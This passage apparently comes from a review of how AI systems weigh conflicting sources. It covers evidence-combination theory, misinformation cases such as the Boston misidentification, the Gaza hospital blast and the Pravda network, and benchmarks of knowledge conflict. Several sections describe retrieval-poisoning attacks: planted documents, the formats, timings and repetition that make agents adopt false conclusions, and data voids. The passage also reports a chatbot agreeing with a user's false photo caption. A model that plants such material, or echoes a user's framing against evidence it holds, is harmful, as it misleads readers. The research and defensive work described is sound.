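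Like Hwang and colleagues' source ratings, these methods reward agreement, so they tend to fail when most sources repeat the same error. Each round then increases confidence in that error. Copy detection can sometimes prevent this, because its formula also uses how rarely two sources differ. But the *Survey* points out that shared errors don't help reveal copying when everyone has copied a source that is usually right, so a rare mistake by a major news agency would go undetected.

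The basic model assumes that independent sources scatter their errors evenly over the possible wrong answers. This assumption fails when many people honestly believe the same false thing, and the algorithm may then wrongly classify them as copiers or accept their answer as true. The basic model also covers only direct copying between pairs of sources, and it treats two answers as completely different unless they match exactly, so "about 200 dead" and "203 dead" would conflict.

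For an AI synthesis, the lack of data may matter more than any of this. Copy detection works best when two sources have answered hundreds of the same questions. Six articles about one ship provide very little to compare, so a system would do better to look for explicit attributions such as "CNN reported".

### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's two doctors

Bayesian updating requires a prior and a figure for how often a source would make the report if the claim were false, and analysts often have neither. The statistician Arthur Dempster and later Shafer developed a theory that lets analysts leave part of their belief uncommitted. Shafer's model case is a partly reliable witness. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a witness is reliable, in which case what he says is true. If he is unreliable, his testimony is not evidence either way. The theory assigns a *mass* of 0.8 to his claim, 0.2 to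 "don't know" and 0 to the claim being false.

Dempster's rule combines two independent witnesses by multiplying their masses in every pairing. When both support a claim and each gives 0.2 to "don't know", only the pairing of "don't know" with "don't know" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) leaves the matter open, so the claim gets 0.96. When they disagree, the rule discards the contradictory pairings and scales up the rest until they add to 1.

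Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to the scaling in 1979. By 1986, when he published *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, AI researchers had taken up the theory to handle uncertainty in expert systems. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. Doctor A assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while Doctor B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

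| | B: concussion (0.99) | B: tumour (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: meningitis (0.99)** | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
| **A: tumour (0.01)** | contradiction, 0.0099 | tumour, 0.0001 |

The contradictions between the two doctors' diagnoses add up to 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the result is that the patient is certain to have a brain tumour, which both doctors had thought nearly impossible.

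Defenders of Dempster's rule mostly blame the inputs. Doctor A gave concussion no chance and Doctor B gave meningitis none, so if both are right, the patient must have a tumour. Bayesian multiplication with equal priors gives the same answer. If each doctor had put 0.98 on the diagnosis they favoured and 0.01 on each of the other two, Dempster's rule would have given meningitis and concussion about 50% each and the tumour 0.5%.

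A related reply is that the rule assumes fully reliable sources. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes how an analyst can discount unreliable ones before combining them. If the analyst moves 10% of each doctor's mass to "don't know", the result is about 47% each for meningitis and concussion, 1% for a tumour, and 5% still undecided. This seems about right, but someone has to supply the 10%, so the analyst still needs the source grade.

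In 2005 Rolf Haenni argued that the problem was the modelling, not the rule. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, builds on his argument by assuming only that at least one doctor is right. This assigns 98% to "meningitis or concussion" and leaves at most 2% for a tumour. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's own unsolved. Haenni did modify the example, but he was arguing that the original described the situation badly.

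An analyst can also keep the contradiction. An unnormalised version of the rule leaves the 0.9999 in place as a measure of how much the doctors disagree. Ronald Yager's 1987 rule moves it to "don't know", so the value for the tumour stays at 0.0001 and the analyst can see that the two opinions together leave the diagnosis almost entirely uncertain.

*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* notes that people who keep Dempster's rule often recommend checking the level of conflict before trusting the result. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, give a case where this may not help. Suppose Doctor A puts 0.6 on meningitis and 0.4 on "meningitis or concussion", while Doctor B puts 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.5 on a tumour and 0.2 on "don't know". The combined result is exactly Doctor A's opinion. It would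 be the same if Doctor B had put only 0.05 on the tumour, and there would then be hardly any conflict. But this is partly the same problem with the inputs, because Doctor A has again ruled out one possibility completely, this time the tumour.

Dezert and colleagues also modelled the two doctors with a circuit of a battery, switches and lamps, and found that the combined currents matched an average of the opinions rather than the result of Dempster's rule. This is weak evidence because currents add, so the circuit was bound to produce something like an average, whether or not that is the right way to combine diagnoses. The argument has continued, and *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) proposes replacing the theory with possibility theory.

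Dempster's rule is defensible when the sources are independent and the analyst is sure that all of them are accurate, even if incomplete. Retrieved web pages rarely meet either condition.

### EvidentialRAG

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies these ideas to retrieval-augmented generation. The system retrieves five passages. A small language model identifies which answer each passage supports, merges different wordings of the same answer ("NYC" and "New York City"), and scores the strength of the evidence. The system then converts the scores into masses. If there are two candidate answers and a passage scores 8 for one and 0 for the other, the system assigns a mass of 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 to the first answer and 0.2 to "don't know". An irrelevant passage scores close to zero, so almost all of its mass goes to "don't know".

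The system then combines the passages one at a time. It moves 60% of any conflict to "don't know" and shares the rest among the answers. Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on answer X and another puts 0.8 on answer Y. The conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule would discard it and leave only 0.11 on "don't know", whereas EvidentialRAG leaves 0.42 there. If the "don't know" value is below 0.35, a larger model answers the question. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it has to explain that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 it declines to give a definite answer. At 0.42, the reader would learn about both X and Y.

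*ERA* (2026) uses Dempster's rule for a related purpose, to measure how far retrieved text conflicts with what the model absorbed in training.

Hossain and colleagues tested their system on questions whose retrieved evidence was unreliable or contradictory. They compared it with plain RAG and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of retrieved passages and takes corrective action when they look poor.

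| | Plain RAG | Corrective RAG | EvidentialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an unsupported or contradicted statement | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| Conflicts that the answer explained properly | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |
| Answers that declined or stayed non-committal | 5.2% | 25.1% | 39.2% |

The system answered less often, which explains some of the improvement but probably not all of it, because a separate score for factual accuracy also rose. On ordinary questions, the system did about as well as Corrective RAG. It took 1.7 times as long as plain RAG, while Corrective RAG took 2.9 times as long.

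The choice of combination rule affected how many answers contained a bad statement. With Dempster's original rule in the same system, 45.6% did, no better than Corrective RAG. Moving all of the conflict to "don't know", as Yager's rule does, lowered this to 35.2%, about the same as the new rule's 34.8%. The instructions to the model had an even larger effect. When the researchers kept the new rule but removed the three-way choice of how to answer, the figure rose to 54.1%. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model that it may report a disagreement.

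Even so, about a third of the answers contained a bad statement, and almost half of the conflicts were not properly explained. The tests used Llama 3 models from 2024, and current models may do better with or without the extra components. A language model did most of the marking, but people checked a sample of 200 responses. Based on that check, the researchers revised their estimate of the system's share of answers with a bad statement from 33.1% to 34.8%, and of its share of properly explained conflicts from 52.5% to 51.2%.

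The method also has a weakness that the tests did not examine. It combines passages in sequence, so their order can change the outcome. For example, suppose two passages support X and one supports Y, and all three are equally strong. By the published formulas, if the Y passage comes last, "don't know" ends at 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. If the Y passage comes first or second, "don't know" ends at 0.22 and the system answers X without reporting a disagreement.

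Repetition is a bigger problem. Hossain and colleagues treat all passages as equally reliable, and leave source credibility and provenance to future work. Their combination rule also treats every passage as independent evidence. One passage with 0.8 on an answer leaves 0.2 on "don't know", but three copies of it leave only 0.008. A false story that several sites have copied will score over 99% if the only passage that disagrees isn't among the top five.

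## False and planted material in open sources

Journalists and open-source investigators work from public material, so when they make a mistake, outsiders can often work out which check failed. Some of these mistakes began as guesses or bad translations. Others began with false material that someone published on purpose, which may now be aimed partly at AI systems.

### The wrong suspect in Boston

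Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Three days later the FBI published grainy pictures of two suspects and asked the public to identify them. Within hours, a few Twitter users, one of them a former classmate, wrote that a suspect looked like Sunil Tripathi, a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. Users of the discussion site Reddit took up the idea.

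Until then, the only evidence was a resemblance. At about 2.43 a.m. on 19 April, a Twitter user wrote that Boston police had named two suspects, "Mike Mulugeta" and Tripathi. Seven minutes later, a television journalist posted the same names and attributed them to the police scanner, the radio traffic between officers. A BuzzFeed reporter repeated the claim to 90,000 followers and added that Reddit had been right "per the police scanner", as Longreads recounts.

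The police had named neither man as a suspect. According to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015), an officer had spelled out a surname over the scanner in an unrelated matter ("M as in Mike, Mulugeta"), and nobody there had mentioned Tripathi. It is still unclear where the first user got the names. Tripathi's most likely came from the online speculation. If so, this was what analysts call *circular reporting*, because Reddit's guess was repeated as police information and then seemed to confirm the original guess.

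*Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) found that tweets accusing Tripathi jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 between 2.40 and 3 a.m. There were 22,819 false tweets in total and 4,485 corrections, so a system that counted posts would have favoured the accusation five to one. This was one of the better-corrected rumours; the ratio of false tweets to corrections was 44 to one for another, about a girl supposedly killed while running the race.

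Reporters from several large news organisations rang the Tripathi family that night, and his sister had 58 missed calls between 3 and 4 a.m. Ringing people is normally a good way to check a story, but the family could not know what officers had said on the radio, so the useful check was the audio or the transcripts Reddit users were making of it. The FBI named the real suspects a little before 6.45 a.m., and the rumour ended within a few hours. Tripathi had killed himself on 16 March, a month before the bombing.

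### The hospital explosion in Gaza

On the evening of 17 October 2023, an explosion killed many displaced people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The health ministry of the Hamas-led government blamed an Israeli air strike. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reports that by 2.09 p.m. in New York, the newspaper's home page had the headline "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say". The words "Israeli Strike" stayed in the headline until 4.01 p.m., when the editors added Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket had misfired.

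The headline named its source but didn't indicate how well that source could know what had happened. Officials on one side of a war had identified the weapon within two hours, in the dark, before anyone else had examined the site. The paper's editors later wrote that their early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. An AI synthesis can make the same mistake even when its citation is accurate.

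At least 14 major outlets reported that, according to the ministry, 500 or more people had died, but all of them may have relied on one mistranslation. For Silent Lunch's *Did the Entire Media Industry Misquote a Hamas Spokesperson?*, an independent journalist asked a dozen reporters and press offices for the original statement, and none supplied it. The journalist then found an interview on Al Jazeera's Arabic Twitter account, and two hired translators agreed that the ministry's spokesman had spoken of over 500 "victims" or "casualties". Al Jazeera's English account had posted "killed" 11 minutes before the Arabic post.

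This is plausible but unproven, because the spokesman may have given another interview. The ministry also later counted 471 dead, close to 500. Human Rights Watch (2023) could not corroborate that count and thought it out of proportion to the visible damage. The director of the hospital that received the victims put the number closer to 250.

Physical evidence led most investigators to doubt the air-strike explanation. Human Rights Watch measured the crater from photographs and found it about 90 by 60 centimetres and at most 40 deep, which is inconsistent with a large bomb. The fireball and the sound before the blast were both consistent with a rocket. The organisation called a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely", but it could not identify the munition and said further investigation was needed to establish who fired it. A Hamas official said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the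 water", while a witness said interior ministry employees had taken away all the shrapnel.

Part of the case for a misfired rocket then turned out to be wrong too. On 21 October, the Associated Press (AP) had published an analysis that relied heavily on an Al Jazeera clip, in which a rocket seemed to veer off and break up just before the explosion. The Daily Beast reported that American and Israeli officials had cited the same clip. Six experts told AP that fragments of this rocket had most likely hit the hospital. Hours after AP published, an open-source analyst pointed out footage from a livestream camera in Bat Yam, an Israeli town 38 miles away. It showed that the projectile had come from Israel and had broken up much too far away for its fragments to have hit the hospital. The six experts had all judged its distance from a single viewpoint, and asking more experts about the same clip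 would not have exposed the error.

AP withdrew the clip but kept its conclusion. Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month’s deadly Gaza hospital explosion* cites the modest damage and other videos of Palestinian rockets heading towards the hospital seconds before the blast. That position is reasonable, but losing a video that an analysis relied on heavily should reduce confidence in its conclusion unless new evidence makes up the difference, and AP said only that its assessment had not changed. The research group Forensic Architecture rejects the misfire explanation altogether, and Airwars, which records civilian casualties, still described a fierce dispute in October 2025.

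An AI system that retrieves pages from the week of the explosion will find the ministry's claim, the figure of 500 and the Al Jazeera clip, all from reputable outlets. Later corrections may be on different pages, which the search has to find separately.

### Real strikes, doubtful videos

On 15 June 2025, during Israel's twelve-day war with Iran, two explosions hit the area around Quds Square in Tehran's Tajrish district. Ynet's *Cars in Quds Square flew into the air* gives a reported death toll of 18. Nobody disputes that the strikes happened. Iranian state television later broadcast a clip of them, apparently filmed from a security monitor. In the clip, the second blast throws cars into the air.

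Experts reached opposite verdicts on this clip, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, an article by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS. Fact-checkers and forensics experts declared it genuine. Some had matched its buildings to the real street and compared it with other verified footage, and one had worked out the exact coordinates of both strikes. AI-detection specialists who then examined it for WITNESS found blurred patches that could indicate editing, and thought the motorcycles and pedestrians reacted unnaturally to the blast.

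Matching the buildings establishes where the scene is set, and other footage establishes that a strike took place, but somebody could still have altered part of the picture. The blurring is inconclusive because filming a monitor and compressing the result also degrades an image, and detection tools work poorly on such material. Both groups could be partly right if the clip is real footage that somebody retouched.

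Reports differ even on when the clip first appeared. The Reuters Institute article says it was circulating on 15 June, the day of the strike. But The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) says state television aired it on 3 July, and BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) described it on 4 July as recently released. The July date is probably correct. It would have left more than two weeks for editing, but that isn't evidence that anyone edited the clip.

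A synthesis can avoid most of this problem by reporting the strikes based on the other evidence, describing the clip as disputed, and leaving out any detail that appears only in the clip.

The outcome was clearer for a video of another real strike, Israel's attack on Tehran's Evin prison on 23 June. Within minutes of the attack, an account on X posted what looked like security footage of the entrance exploding. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and major newsrooms treated it as authentic. DW's *Fact check* (2025) concluded four days later that it was probably AI-generated. The sign above the door was wrong, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, told CBS News in *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* that somebody may have made the video with a tool that animates still images.

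The strike was real, but the fake video misrepresented it. The video showed a clean hit on a gate, whereas the actual attack killed and injured prisoners, visiting relatives and people nearby (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anyone who confirmed the strike and then accepted the video would have been wrong about the casualties.

The clip also seems to have been planted. Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2026) connects it to PRISONBREAK, a network of fake profiles whose activity was partly synchronised with the Israeli campaign. Citizen Lab considered other explanations and judged that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor it closely supervised, was most likely running the network.

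### Chatbots as image verifiers

Many people now ask chatbots whether a picture is real. In June 2025, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors in Los Angeles, where the government had sent them during protests. Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified the photographs as coming from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan. According to the Reuters Institute article, Grok based its answer on the uniforms and makeshift conditions. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, would have led to the *Chronicle*. As in the Boston case, the error came from relying on a resemblance without checking it.

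In WITNESS's own tests, Google's chatbot Gemini correctly identified a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when asked a neutral question. When the tester claimed to have read that the photograph showed the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and added supporting details. ChatGPT and Gemini both said an AI-generated picture of Times Square was real and described its landmarks.

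In another test, the WITNESS staff edited a picture of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They made the building look intact and added a timestamp from that October. Gemini found the shadows consistent with the time of day, but mentioned the fire only when the tester asked whether the building still looked like that. It apparently had information about the fire but did not use it to check the date.

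These failures were selected, so they don't give an error rate. They also involve models from 2025, and WITNESS got better answers to one of its questions when it asked again later. But the Kyiv test is worth repeating on any new model, because people often send a picture with the caption they found it under.

Corrections on social media increasingly come from AI as well. X attaches a Community Note to a misleading post when enough users with differing views rate the note helpful. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of all notes rated helpful in September 2026. People still rate the notes, so a published note has had some human review. But when a synthesis cites a chatbot's answer and a Community Note as separate checks, both may come from the same model.

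### The Pravda network

The Dutch open-source investigator Nico Dekens thinks analysts should now ask of any source, "Was this source manufactured to be found?" His *Evidence Poisoning* describes how a false screenshot might pass through reposts and a low-quality news site into an AI summary, which somebody then quotes as a new source. His examples are invented, but the Pravda network is a real operation that may work this way.

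Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated the network published over three million articles a year. Hardly anyone visits the sites, so the nonprofit suggested they were meant for the software that gathers text for AI systems, and named the practice "LLM grooming".

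Planted articles can reach a chatbot through its training text or its search component. Those in the training text are hard to trace and harder to remove. When one comes through search, the answer usually links to it, and the developer can block the site.

NewsGuard, which scores news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims the network had spread. It asked each chatbot three questions about each claim. One was neutral, another assumed the claim was true, and the third was worded as if by someone trying to produce disinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

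Maxim Alyukov and three colleagues published a much lower figure in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. They put questions about Russian disinformation to four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated a false claim. Another measure gives a much smaller gap between the studies:

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 10 | 4 |
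| Answers that repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked or referred to the network's sites | 12% | 8% |

So the chatbots came across Pravda pages at fairly similar rates in the two tests. The studies differ mainly in how often the answers endorsed a falsehood, which depends a lot on the question. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 5% of its answers to neutral questions and 48% of its answers to the other two kinds. NewsGuard's mix of questions would give an average of 34%, and a test with only neutral questions would give 5%. These figures are invented, but they show that the same chatbot could produce both results. Alyukov and colleagues also objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they warned that the claim was unverified.

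The right mix of questions depends on the purpose. Ordinary users do ask leading questions, often because they have already seen the false story. A newspaper that wants to know what its readers will encounter needs a realistic mix. A developer who wants to know how easily people can misuse the product also needs hostile questions.

The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found that references to Pravda sites were concentrated on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. Researchers call such a subject a *data void*. If almost nobody else has written about an invented scandal in a small town, a chatbot's search has little else to return. On this account, chatbots cite the network because good pages are missing, and there is little evidence that the network has manipulated the models.

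Data voids seem to explain the links better than "grooming" does, but the network could still do harm. Someone who invents a story also creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has yet had reason to mention it. Fact-checkers can fill a void by publishing something accurate, but that would do little about a falsehood that a model had already learned in training. Asking the same questions with web search switched off could help separate the two causes. If the false answers disappear, they came from the search results.

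Later tests in 2025 also found that a question's wording affects how often chatbots cite sources linked to the Russian state. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, asked four chatbots 300 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited such sources, ranging from roughly a tenth for neutral questions to a quarter for malicious ones. These answers did not necessarily endorse the sources, because a chatbot can cite Russian state media to report what Moscow claims.

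NewsGuard's broader test of false claims in the news found that its ten chatbots repeated 35% of them in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The share they correctly debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. Both shares rose because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer, which they did for 31% of questions a year earlier. The products have changed since, so these figures are a poor guide to the exact rates in late 2026.

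### Defences and their costs

Laboratory experiments suggest that an attacker needs far fewer pages than Pravda publishes. In *PoisonedRAG*, Wei Zou and colleagues added five planted texts per question to a collection of millions, and the RAG system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size gave little protection, because only the top few passages reach the model. An attacker on the open web has a harder job, since the planted pages must first outrank everything else on the subject.

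**Source lists.** A developer can block the Pravda sites in an afternoon, but the network can register new addresses just as quickly. Its stories also appear on sites that a developer couldn't sensibly block. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes. Blocking also hinders analysts who study propaganda, because they need to read it. For them, the system should keep the pages and label them as evidence of what the network is claiming.

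**Reading each document separately.** In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted passage can influence how it treats the rest. Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and the system then combines the answers. If two of ten passages are planted, they can corrupt only two of the ten answers. With suitable rules for combining the answers, the researchers could prove a minimum level of accuracy for a given number of planted passages.

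The system has to run the model ten times, although the runs are short and can happen at once. It also gets worse at questions whose answer is spread over several documents. If one page gives a ship's position and another gives the location of a port, neither alone shows that the ship was in the port. The guarantee also requires the planted passages to be a minority, which often isn't true in a data void. If eight honest passages don't mention the invented scandal and two planted ones do, the only answers come from the planted ones. The system would have to treat the lack of any mention in the other eight as a warning, but it could then reject a true story that only one or two outlets have found so far.

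**Origin checks on media.** Some cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record of when and how they made a file, under a standard called C2PA. Changing the file afterwards breaks the signature or adds an entry to the record. These records would help with a clip like the one from Evin prison if news organisations came to expect them. Most genuine footage now has no record, and many platforms remove records on upload, so a missing one means very little. A record that identifies someone who filmed the police or an army can also endanger them.

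A signature certifies a video file but doesn't verify the scene that was filmed. The Tajrish clip, for example, was apparently a recording of a monitor. A signed version would prove only that someone had filmed a monitor, and experts would still disagree about what was on the screen.

Where there is no signed record, investigators look for the earliest copy of an image or run software that detects AI. The search often exposes old footage with a new caption, but it takes time and fails on new fakes. Detectors miss some fakes, and Small Wars Journal's *You Can’t Spell PAI Without AI* (2025) warns that they can also flag real photographs as fake, which makes it easier to dismiss true evidence. The same article says that handling false information takes an analyst at least as much effort as handling useful information, so large numbers of easily made fakes use up analysts' time even if they catch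 every one.

**People on the ground.** Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that the US military should feed its AI systems with structured reports from soldiers and researchers who have seen a place for themselves. An observer in Tajrish could have said whether cars flew into the air. But observers are expensive and slow, and they cannot be everywhere. Their reports also need grading like any others, because people can lie about what they saw, as Curveball did when he falsely claimed to have seen the mobile laboratories himself.

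## Which side a language model believes when documents conflict

When a false page gets past every defence, the model has to write an answer from it and the true pages together. But most conflicts have more ordinary causes than planted material, and the right answer depends on the cause.

### Why documents disagree

The table below adapts the categories that Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues proposed in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025).

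| Cause | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Pages give Michael Jordan's birth year as 1963 and 1956 | Gives both years and explains which Jordan each belongs to |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 and 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the latest figure, perhaps with the older ones as history |
| Difference of opinion | Some pages recommend fasting for people with diabetes and others warn against it | Sets out both sides neutrally |
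| Error | A page says a season of *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017, the date it ended | Gives the correct date, 4 April, and ignores the page |
| Deliberate falsehood | The fake video of the strike on Evin prison | Rejects it, and checks anything else from the same source |

The two Jordan pages only seem to conflict, because one is about the basketball player and the other is about a professor. Cattan and colleagues call such answers "complementary". They also put errors and deliberate falsehoods in one category, since a good answer rejects both. The difference still matters when judging a source's other claims, because a network that planted one false story has probably planted more, while a site that got one date wrong may be otherwise reliable.

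No single rule works for all five rows. Using the newest page works for the marriage count, but that rule would also favour a new page that contains an old mistake. Reporting both sides works for fasting, but it would give the wrong *Prison Break* date the same standing as the right one.

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test whether models can tell these cases apart. It has 458 questions, each with about nine web pages from Google searches. Two annotators labelled each set of pages independently and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. Of the questions, 161 had no conflict, 115 had complementary answers, 115 had conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 had outdated pages, and 5 had false information.

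With an ordinary prompt, the models handled the conflict appropriately in 59% to 68% of their answers. When the researchers told the models the correct category of conflict, the average rose by 24 points. Asking a model to work out the category first added only 9 points, probably because even the best model identified it correctly just 65% of the time. Another model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 89% of a sample.

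Questions of opinion were the hardest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its "thinking" mode, handled only 36% of them appropriately, typically because it gave only one side or heavily favoured it. Working out the question's category first raised this to 73%. Where the pages agreed or some were merely out of date, the usual mistake was hedging about a settled answer. On questions with one correct answer, all the models included it about nine times in ten. They were worse at recognising whether a question had one answer or several. *ConflictScore* (2026) takes up the separate question of whether an answer mentions a conflict at all, regardless of which side it favours.

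Five cases of false information are far too few to show how models handle it. Cattan and colleagues think there were so few because search engines keep bad pages out of the top ten results. That may be true for popular questions, but it is less likely in a data void.

### Documents against the model's training

A RAG system has to resolve conflicts between the documents it retrieves and what the model learned in training, as well as conflicts among the documents.

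Early studies of conflicts between a document and a model's training seemed incompatible. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how each team made its false documents. Longpre's team swapped one name in a real passage, so the rest still fitted the original name. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

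Jeripity Venkata put 450 trivia questions to five models. One question was who directed the film *Supercock*. The answer is Gus Trikonis, but the models were first shown a sentence naming David Nutter. When only a false sentence like this came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the model had already answered the question itself and was then given the false sentence as a new, conflicting source, the figures fell to 85% and 84%.

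Under those conditions, the models followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it for 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of well-known ones. The wording of the task had an even larger effect. The models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it. They still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

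The 99% figure probably overstates the problem, because someone asked about a sentence they have just read may reasonably treat the question as a reading test. It is a clearer failure when a model repeats the false sentence after being told to use its own knowledge.

In many cases a model should follow the document, since it can't have learned this month's figures in training. In the health tests of *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), GPT-5's answers to one set of questions matched the accepted answer 86% of the time without documents and 95% of the time with a helpful one. On another set, three open models scored lowest when given deliberately misleading documents. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by making a model always favor documents or always favor its training. The effect of fame also makes data voids riskier, because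 a false document has the most influence on subjects the model knows least about.

### Documents against one another

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two real web passages that supported opposite answers. For most of the models, the answer agreed more often with passages that closely matched the question.

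Editing a passage to add scientific references or make its tone more neutral had no effect or made the models slightly less likely to adopt its answer. Adding the words "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, made them considerably more likely to do so, although this gave them no new evidence. The models included Llama 2, GPT-4 and an early Claude, all long since replaced.

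*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviews research on how website owners can get AI search tools to cite their pages. In the largest experiment it describes, with 252,000 trials on six models, a page's relevance and its position in the model's input most influenced which source the model cited first. But a model's answer can cite a page first and still contradict it.

**Style and authority.** Presentation seems to matter more in recent tests than it did in Wan and colleagues' tests. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a model write documents supporting it, attributed to invented institutions. They planted these documents in the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models, and gave them to Google's Gemini Deep Research as local files. The figures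 below are the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion when three documents were planted.

| Planted documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority institution | 61% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority institution | 58% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority institution | 46% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority institution | 53% | 41% |
| News article, high-authority institution | 44% | 34% |
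| Social media post, high-authority institution | 38% | 28% |

These results don't strictly contradict the 2024 ones. Wan and colleagues altered existing web passages, whereas Zhu and colleagues generated whole documents, and a document written as a paper may appear to contain more evidence than one written as a post. Still, anyone planting a story now has a reason to format it as a paper.

Zhu and colleagues found that the position of the planted documents in the search results hardly affected adoption, which was 66% when they were at the top, 66% when they were spread throughout and 65% when they were at the bottom. An agent reads so many results that the order of any one list may matter little. The timing of the documents had a larger effect. Adoption was 41% when they arrived before the research began, 44% when they arrived during it, and 86% when they arrived just before the agent wrote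 its report, too late for further searches to find anything better.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and attributed each table to a different kind of source. The tables described invented people, places and products, so the models could not answer from their training. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts.

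The researchers then tried to overturn this ranking by giving the social media answer more support against a single government table:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| Two accounts named above one table | 6 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models ended up favouring the social media answer. A second copy from the same account adds no evidence, yet it affected the models almost as much as a copy from a second account did. Naming the second account without repeating the table had very little effect. The models seem to have responded mainly to the repeated text.

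Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success training one small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. A developer could also delete exact duplicates before giving the documents to the model.

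Extra documents had less effect on the open-source research agents. One planted document led to the false conclusion in 55% of reports, three in 61% and five in 58%. Extra documents may add little when one already works more than half the time. With Gemini Deep Research, three documents doubled the rate from 27% to 54%. But the agent was given them as files, and a system might reasonably give those more weight than pages it found itself.

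### RAMDocs and MADAM-RAG

Most of these tests contain one kind of conflict at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test set that mixes them. Each of its 500 questions is ambiguous and has one to three valid answers among its documents, with one to three documents for each answer. The researchers also added up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents per question and up to two false ones, made by replacing the correct answer in a real passage with a wrong one. On average, a question has between five and six documents. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

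The same team proposed a method called MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of one model debate the documents. Suppose the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for the professor, and a third gives 1998, which is false.

1. The system gives each document to a separate copy of the model, called an agent. Each agent answers from its own document without seeing the others, so the only document about the professor can't get lost among several about the player.
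2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers. It writes a combined answer and an explanation, for example that 1963 and 1956 refer to different people and that 1998 is inconsistent with the rest.
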